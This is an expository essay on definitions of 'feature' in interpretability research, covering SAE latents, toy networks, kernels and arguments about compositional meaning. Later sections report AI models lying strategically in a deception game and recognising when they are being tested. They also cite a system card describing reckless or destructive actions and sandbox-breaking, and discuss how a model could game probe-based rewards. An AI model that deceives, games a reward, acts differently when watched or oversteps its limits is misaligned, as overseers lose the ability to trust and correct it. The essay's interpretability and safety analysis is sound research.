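Other researchers apply the word to the direction itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. Joshi and colleagues accept any subspace, such as a line or a plane, and say that showing it means anything takes separate evidence. They describe SAE latents as the dominant current use of the word and list circuit nodes as another. A circuit is a diagram of the parts of a network that produce some behaviour. Its nodes can be latents or whole attention heads or MLPs, so what counts as a feature in this sense depends partly on how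 finely the researcher has drawn the diagram.

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues give the broadest definition of a feature inside a model. They define a feature associated with a concept as a "geometric structure" in activation space whose activation predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. This covers directions, circles and curves. It excludes the direction (1, −1) in the neural spam filter because that direction separated the two emails but had no effect on the verdict.

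The survey is less clear about whether people have to understand the concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description. But the passage that introduces their definition of a feature restricts features to concepts people can interpret. A chemical structure that AlphaFold represented but people didn't know about would meet the definition but not the restriction.

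### Eggs and cubes

Interpretability researchers have used a toy example to show how much the number of features depends on the definition. A network classifies twenty images by type of object: five each of red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes. One layer has a coordinate for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and another for shape (1 for egg, −1 for cube), so a red egg is (1, 1) and a blue cube is (−1, −1). Other dimensions hold small details, such as how furry or translucent the surface is.

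In the next layer, the neuron for red eggs adds the two coordinates and subtracts 1. This gives 1 for a red egg, −1 for a red cube or a blue egg, and −3 for a blue cube, so after ReLU the neuron is active only for red eggs. The other three types have similar neurons.

Described as a program, this network has two variables, colour and shape. But "red egg" also meets the definition of a feature as a property that the network represents and researchers can manipulate. The dot product with (0.71, 0.71) is highest for red eggs, and adding (2, 2) to a blue cube's vector changes the network's answer to "red egg". By this definition, and by the survey's, the four object types are also features. A list of the network's answers to the twenty images would completely describe what it does on those images, but would give no information about any other image.

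If a feature is an SAE latent, the number of features depends on the size of the SAE. Suppose the details of each image add a vector of length 0.5, at right angles to the colour and shape axes and to the details of every other image. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the total activation. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the two smaller SAEs don't encode these details.

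| Latents | What they represent | Average squared error | Average total activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | red; egg | 0.25 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | the four object types | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.39 |
| 20 | the twenty images | 0 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

With two latents, the SAE can use (−1, −1) as its constant and add 2 along the colour axis for red objects and 2 along the shape axis for eggs. With four, it can have one latent for each type, which lowers the total activation. With twenty, each latent can point exactly at one image's vector, so the SAE also captures the details and the error disappears. The network is the same in every row. Training favours memorising once the SAE has enough latents, because the loss doesn't reward finding the network's own variables.

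This is a risk, but it may not happen in every wide SAE. Real SAEs have far fewer latents than the billions of activation vectors they train on, so they cannot memorise each vector. Learning latents for combinations of properties, instead of for single properties, requires far fewer latents than memorisation, and the meta-SAE results for "Einstein" suggest that SAEs do this.

### Features as a change in the kernel

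Learning theorists often say that a network as a whole has learned features if its kernel changes during training. The kernels of the 1990s were fixed measures of similarity that a designer picked. A network's kernel, K(x, z), measures how strongly a small training step on input x affects the output on input z. To compute it, one multiplies the rate at which the output on x changes with each weight by the same rate for z, then adds up the products over all the weights. If the kernel stays fixed during training, the network behaves like a kernel method and uses only the features it had at the start.

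Suppose a network has to detect only colour, and its output is a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where x₁ is colour, x₂ is shape, and a, w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Its kernel is

K(x, z) = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂) + a²(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂).

If a starts at 1 and the other weights at 0, the kernel is x₁z₁ + x₂z₂. Colour and shape count equally, so a red egg and a red cube have a similarity of 1 − 1 = 0. Training in very small steps, with outputs of 1 for red and −1 for blue, raises a to about 1.27 and w₁ to about 0.79, and leaves w₂ at 0. The kernel is then about 2.24x₁z₁ + 1.62x₂z₂, which raises the similarity of the red egg and the red cube to 0.62. The network now generalises more readily between objects of the same colour.

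Whether this happens depends partly on the starting weights. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, note that very large starting weights put a network in the "kernel regime", in which the kernel hardly changes. With very small starting weights, the loss tends to fall in steps. It stays level while inactive neurons slowly turn towards useful directions, then drops when one of them grows. Each drop marks a new feature. In one of their experiments, a network learning to add numbers encoded by three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, learned the waves in order from strongest to weakest.

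Kunin and colleagues could name the features because the network was small and the task was mathematical. In general, a change in the kernel shows that a network has learned features but not what those features are. The definition is therefore much more useful for studying training than for studying what a trained language model represents.

### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

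In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) of Google DeepMind argued against the hope of fully describing a model by finding and labelling all of its feature directions. The essay separates two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak form, networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and in the strong form, all or nearly all of them. Smith thought the evidence for the weak form was good, but pointed out that finding many such directions is little reason to believe the strong form.

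A complete set of labels also requires each direction to have a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. This is a separate assumption, because a network could represent everything as directions and still have many that nobody can understand.

It is also unclear what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" could be one simple concept or a compound of breeds, and "greyhound" seems just as simple as "dog". Making the list longer doesn't solve the problem. Smith cites Funes, a Borges character with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale". Unlike digits, these names don't show how numbers are related. The SAE with twenty latents has the same defect, since none of its latents shows that red eggs and red cubes have anything in common.

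A further objection is that some variables may not correspond to anything in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step often keeps a count of the repetitions. The program needs this counter, but someone who looked only at the texts that made it high or low would probably find no pattern. Smith expected transformers to contain such variables but had no confirmed example. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't qualify, because the number of characters in a line is a property of the text.

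The last objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something tacitly, without representing it anywhere. A chess program could store the rule for how knights move and look it up. But something then has to apply the rule, and if that also works by looking up a rule, the process never ends. At some point the program must behave correctly without looking up a rule. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another after searching through many possible continuations. It stores the decision, but the reason for it may exist only in the search as a whole.

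The argument about rules shows that a list of features can't completely describe a model, because it leaves out the processing that gives the features their effects. The argument is less damaging to the strong form itself, since a defender can reply that directions hold all the values a network works with, while the weights apply the rules. Smith later wrote that the title should have said "is wrong", and that the regress had probably always ruled out versions in which every feature has a meaning of its own. To Smith, a version in which directions are the network's main internal format, whatever they mean, seemed more defensible but still doubtful.

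One reader objected that existing methods couldn't show whether the strong form was false or was true but involved directions people don't understand. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that is hard to describe as directions would be evidence against the strong form, and gave the circles for days of the week as an example. Given the later experiments on weekdays, the character count is a better example.

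### Leaving the term open or choosing by purpose

Some researchers respond to these difficulties by leaving "feature" without a precise definition for now. If the field had defined a feature as a direction in 2022, a circle would not have counted as one, and nobody could have discovered circular features. Barez and colleagues stay agnostic about the mathematical form of features and treat current methods as approximations. The researchers who offered three working definitions in 2022 were also reluctant to commit to one.

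But a loose definition can also protect a hypothesis from any evidence against it. According to Smith, people often rescue the feature hypothesis by making the definition vaguer. The field as a whole can work with an open term, but a paper that tests a claim has to fix the term's meaning. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem much as Lee and colleagues proposed, by stating the linear representation hypothesis only for a chosen set of properties.

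Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is the only correct one, and the more useful one depends on what the scientist wants to know. By this reasoning, it isn't necessarily an error when a latent splits into several in a larger SAE. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a more precise explanation than a crude intervention does.

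Each of the three descriptions of the egg network has a use. The twenty cases are enough for someone who only needs to check those images. The four types suit a tester who has confirmed that the network treats all red eggs alike and so wants to try one object of each type. Someone who wants to predict how the network will respond to a new object needs the two properties. For example, a red pyramid might have the vector (1, 0), since it is red but neither an egg nor a cube. Before ReLU, the neurons for red eggs and red cubes would then both be at 0 and those for blue objects at −2, so the two red types would tie for the highest value.

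Choosing a description by purpose is the more convincing approach, as long as the choice doesn't replace evidence. Preferring the four-type description won't make it predict how the network handles pyramids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that an explanation should match the model's internal computation step by step, even though the right level of detail depends on who is asking. Joshi and colleagues add that experiments usually narrow the options to a group of descriptions that fit equally well, just as Cartesian and polar coordinates can describe the same position. Purpose is a good reason to pick one description from that group.

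### Which disagreements are about words

If two researchers disagree but would expect the same result from every experiment, their disagreement is only about words. This is true of disagreements over whether to call an SAE's latents "features", provided nobody infers from the name what the model uses. It is also true of disagreements over whether "feature" means a property of the input or the direction that encodes the property. The learning-theory sense hardly conflicts with the others, because it describes a change during training.

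The dispute over whether the egg network has two features or four is partly about wording. The neuron for red eggs takes a dot product with (1, 1), which one can describe either as adding colour to shape or as comparing the object with a template for red eggs. But researchers could also disagree about how the network produces the vectors, and an experiment can settle that. One part of the network might write the colour coordinate and another the shape, in which case removing the colour part would make the network confuse red eggs with blue eggs while still telling eggs from cubes. Alternatively, four separate detectors might each write the whole vector for one type of object, and removing one would affect only that type.

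Arguments about directions often mix two factual claims. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish linear representation, in which the activations are a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a linear readout can recover each feature. The two features that shared one dimension in the 2022 toy model had the first property but not the second. The difference affects how many features fit in a layer. If at most k of m features are active at once and nonlinear readouts are allowed, a number of neurons proportional to k × log(m/k) is enough. For a million features with 100 active, k × log(m/k) is about 921 using natural logarithms, so some constant multiple of 921 neurons is enough.

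How networks work also determines whether the strong form is true and whether networks have many internal variables like loop counters. Evidence on loop counters is thin, partly because researchers usually interpret a unit by looking at the text that activates it, and that text would show little sign of a counter. Tacit knowledge is even harder to test, since failing to find a direction for knowledge a model has could mean that the knowledge is tacit or that the search missed the direction.

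## What depends on the definition

Some claims about AI systems are true under one definition of "feature" but false or untestable under another. In this section, the meaning of "feature" depends on the claim being discussed.

### Checking every feature

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in 2022 partly out of concern for safety. They wanted to say with confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and they thought listing all of its features was a promising way to do so. Someone with the full list could check whether any features connect to form a circuit for deception, and might also find dangers nobody had thought to test for. If every neuron had exactly one meaning, a list of the neurons would also be a list of the features. Superposition rules this out, so they treated "solving" superposition as the same task as listing the features.

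This strategy requires a much stricter definition of "feature" than most research does. One example is enough to show that a model has a feature for scam emails, but to show that it has no feature for deceiving its users, researchers need a finite list of features, a rule for when two entries count as the same feature, and a way to know the list is complete.

SAE latents form a finite list, but researchers choose its length, and a second training run produces a partly different list. The right list would be the variables of the model's own algorithm, but nobody knows how to enumerate them in a large language model.

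Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but their largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. More common concepts were more likely to have their own latent. An SAE with n live latents had an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less often than once in n tokens. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so for an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE would need to be roughly 80 times as large. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding the rest by the same method would take more computation than training the model had.

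### Features too rare to find

In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah suggested that such features might be the "dark matter" of neural networks. The SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood and concluded that the model probably had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. SAEs find the easiest features to detect first, and the hardest may make up most of the total. Without much more efficient methods, researchers might never find them.

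The estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. But a model could combine more general features instead, as it could for the people it knows about. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could identify by combining the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". The amount of dark matter therefore depends on whether a feature is anything the model can distinguish or only a part that it combines with others.

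Fewer features would make the list shorter but not necessarily safer, because a combination of features could then be dangerous. Twelve million latents form about 72 trillion pairs, and labelling each latent as harmless leaves all the pairs unchecked.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" differently, to mean the variance in a model's activations that an SAE leaves unexplained. Rare features could account for some of this variance, but perhaps not all of it. When Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the reconstruction error of SAEs of different sizes, the fit was much better if they assumed that some error would remain however many latents they added. They suggested that the activations might contain noise or some other kind of structure. If latents can't express some of that structure, a list of latents will omit it no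 matter how long the list is.

A complete list could also be useless. Gao and colleagues described an extreme case in which every data point has its own latent. Each entry would then record only one input, so the list wouldn't help anyone learn about inputs that nobody has tried, which was the purpose of the safety check.

The evidence therefore doesn't provide the list that the completeness strategy needs. Researchers can still search for particular dangers, but finding none is much weaker evidence than a complete list would be.

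### "The model has a deception feature"

The claim that a model has a "deception feature" can mean that a latent is active on text about deception, that activating the latent makes the model deceive, or that the latent is active when the model itself is deceiving. Each meaning needs different evidence.

Templeton and colleagues had good evidence that latents in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to text about deception and related themes. For example, one latent for treacherous turns was active on a comment about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market. The model was trained on many stories of betrayal, so it would be surprising if it didn't represent the theme.

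They also found evidence that some latents can cause deceit. When they fixed a latent for secrecy at five times its recorded maximum, the model's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. When they fixed a latent for unsafe code at five times its maximum, the model wrote a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security flaw. As with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, these values are far outside the normal range.

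Neither result shows that the model was deceiving anyone in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. When they asked the model questions about itself, such as how it felt, one of the most active latents concerned AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity, but the model might use that latent to explain that it is harmless.

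The closest the researchers came to observing deceit was when they asked the model to forget a word. A transformer can't do this on request, because the word is still in its input, but the model replied that it had forgotten. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised it to twice its maximum, the model repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. The original reply was false, but the model may have been playing along with an odd request rather than trying to mislead. A search for latents labeled as deception would also have missed the conflict latent.

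*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested whether latents labelled "deception" are active when models lie. It used a game that rewards players for lying about which faction they belong to, and all 38 models tested lied strategically. In SAEs for Gemma and Llama models, latents with automatic labels about deception were seldom active during the lies, and turning them up or down didn't stop the lying.

Ordinary tests of a label could easily miss this problem. Suppose a latent is active on 95 of 100 passages about fraud, on none of 100 random passages, and on one of ten lies the model tells. The label "deception" correctly predicts the latent's activity on 195 of the 200 passages, but a lie detector based on the latent would miss nine of the ten lies.

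The study shows that those labels are a poor guide to lying in that game. The models may still have an internal sign of lying that an SAE missed or an automatic label described as something else. In a separate insider-trading scenario, the combined activations of unlabelled latents differed between groups of responses, though not clearly enough for practical use.

### Representations of being tested

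AI companies now report evidence of this kind in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, combines observation with intervention. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model said it was being tested, or refused to go along with the test, about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. Anthropic's researchers then looked for related patterns in its activations.

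| What they measured | What they inferred |
|---|---|
| Representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. | The model was getting better at recognising tests. |
| These representations were active on staged emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. | The model represented the scenario as artificial. |
| Suppressing them made the model mention tests much less and, in some cases, misbehave more. | Recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, even when it doesn't mention the test. |

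The first inference depends heavily on the name of the representation. A representation of fake or suspicious content should also respond to a phishing email, which isn't a test of the model. The contents list of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* refers to "internal representations of evaluation awareness", a name that contains the interpretation. The suppression experiment is better evidence for that interpretation, because it changed how often the model mentioned tests. The increase in misbehaviour is harder to interpret, since suppressing a general wariness might have the same effect.

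Even with the representations suppressed, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so the results don't suggest that it behaved well only because it thought it was being tested. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that behaves well to pass the test.

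Later cards make similar claims. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. A classifier that can separate activations recorded in tests from those recorded in real use is enough to support the first part of this claim, but the second part requires evidence about how the difference affects what the model does.

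The card for Mythos 5 makes the stronger claim that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. But a representation of rule-breaking could be active because the model is weighing the rule, or because the action resembles others described as forbidden in its training data. Only the first is awareness in the sense that matters for judging the model's intentions. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder wouldn't settle which explanation is right, since they can contain invented details.

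The problem has become more pressing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, and says it also relies on other kinds of evidence, including interpretability.

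### Rewards from a model's activations

In the 2004 driving experiments, the reward was a weighted sum of features that a designer chose. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire took the reward from a model's own activations instead. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make in otherwise plausible answers. Checking every claim with a powerful model and a web search is expensive, so they trained probes to predict the results.

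They had Google's Gemma 3 12B write long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, picked out the claims that could be false and used web searches to check them. The team used these labels to train small classifiers on Gemma's activations. The training procedure then worked as follows:

1. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false.
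2. If a claim looks doubtful, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the response. Another probe uses the copy's activations to estimate whether the response has dealt with the error properly. There is one such probe for retractions and one for corrections.
4. The reward is this estimate multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

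The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of that, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially, 13 from retracting or correcting errors, and 35 from inserting the responses into the answer as the model wrote it, which improved the claims that followed. The system also generated 32 candidate responses to each doubtful claim and used the probes to choose among them. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted responses but no reinforcement learning, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so about half of the full system's reduction didn't depend on training with the new reward.

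Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini with web search. The probes' scores were also better than the ratings Gemma gave in words, so the activations contained information that those ratings did not.

This method needs only a weak definition of a feature. The activations must contain information about whether a claim is true, and a probe must be able to read it. The method doesn't require a list of the model's features, a single direction for truth, or evidence that Gemma itself uses the information. The 2014 work on "CNN features" was similar in this respect, since researchers used a layer's activations as the input to a classifier.

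### When the signal is only a correlate

A probe that predicts truth well may still be detecting something else that often accompanies truth. In a hypothetical set of 200 claims, 100 are written in a textbook style, and 80 of those are true. The other 100 are written in a looser style, and only 20 of those are true. A probe that detects only style can give the textbook claims a score of 0.8 and the others 0.2. It is then right about 80% of the claims, and its scores exactly match the share of true claims in each style.

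Suppose a model trains to raise its score and learns to write everything in textbook style without changing its factual claims. Its average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but half of its claims are still false. Accuracy measured before training can't reveal this, because it depended on a relationship between style and truth that training changes.

A related problem is that a model trained against a probe on its own activations could learn to change those activations without improving its text. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the model, so only the text could affect the score. The change of style in the example could still affect the score, since the new style would also change the frozen copy's activations.

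The team found good evidence that their model hadn't learned to game the reward. Gemini detected fewer false claims in the model's answers, and the number of claims per answer barely changed (63.4, down from 63.6), so the answers hadn't become vaguer. But the final evaluation used the same kind of grading as the original labels, so any consistent error in Gemini's grading could raise both the reward and the measured success. The team audited samples by hand to reduce this risk. They also say the model might learn to evade the probes if trained for longer.

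They hope to apply the method to other behaviour, such as excessive agreement with users. Facts suit the method because a web search can usually show whether a date or name is right. There is no comparable check for whether a model meant to mislead somebody, so if the reward were for honesty, it would be much harder to notice that the probe was detecting only something correlated with honesty.

### Do language models build meaning from parts?

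Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a word's meaning is built from simpler ones. According to one form of holism, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, because they place words with similar meanings near each other. Two models can use different numbers of dimensions and still represent a word the same way, provided it has the same nearest neighbours in both.

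SAEs suggest an alternative, in which the meaning of "king" is a combination of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, calls this the feature composition view and argues that the evidence doesn't support it.

Part of the argument is that rebuilding something from pieces doesn't show that the pieces are parts of its meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical. They could rebuild the words from a shared stock of columns, but no column would be part of what a word means. By the same argument, an SAE's ability to rebuild activations doesn't show that its latents are parts of what the activations mean.

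Unlike strips of paper, latents can often be interpreted, so Grindrod also examines what they represent. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four latents of a one-layer model were noticeably active on the word "growing". They responded to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body. The latent for "grow" supplied most of the meaning, so the analysis barely broke the word's meaning into parts. A random sample of latents from Gemma 2 2B included ones for salt, roofing materials and air conditioning, which seem too specific to be the basic parts of other meanings.

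The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised an older difficulty. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that other part should make sense without "coloured". But anything specific enough to pick out red already implies a colour. The problem is stranger when features vary in strength, because it is unclear what "king" would mean with half the usual amount of "royal". Grindrod does not resolve this difficulty.

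The paper concludes that latents are additional meaningful units in the same network of similarities as words, rather than the building blocks of word meanings. This conclusion requires features to be separate, countable items, but there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod replies that nothing meaningful should lie halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". The weekday steering experiments support this claim for Monday and Tuesday, but it is less plausible for temperatures.

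The argument's main weakness is that its evidence is about latents, while its conclusion is about how language models represent meaning. An SAE can produce oddly specific latents even when the data consist of simple parts, as happened with absorption in a toy example with four known features. Grindrod fairly treats absorption as a reason to doubt that latents are basic meanings, but it is no reason to doubt that the model has basic meanings of its own. The evidence is also thin, consisting mainly of one hand-picked word and two samples of 25 labels.

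There is some evidence that models do combine parts. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents that contributed most to the answer, "Sacramento", were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When the question was instead about his team's biggest rival, the latents for California and Los Angeles had little effect. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, and it concerns facts about a person rather than the meaning of a word.

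A more direct test would remove a candidate part and see which inferences change. If a model builds "king" and "queen" partly from a shared feature for "royal", removing that feature should make the model less likely to infer that either lives in a palace, without changing which one it takes to be a man. If the removal also disrupted inferences about unrelated words and properties, the feature composition view would lose support.
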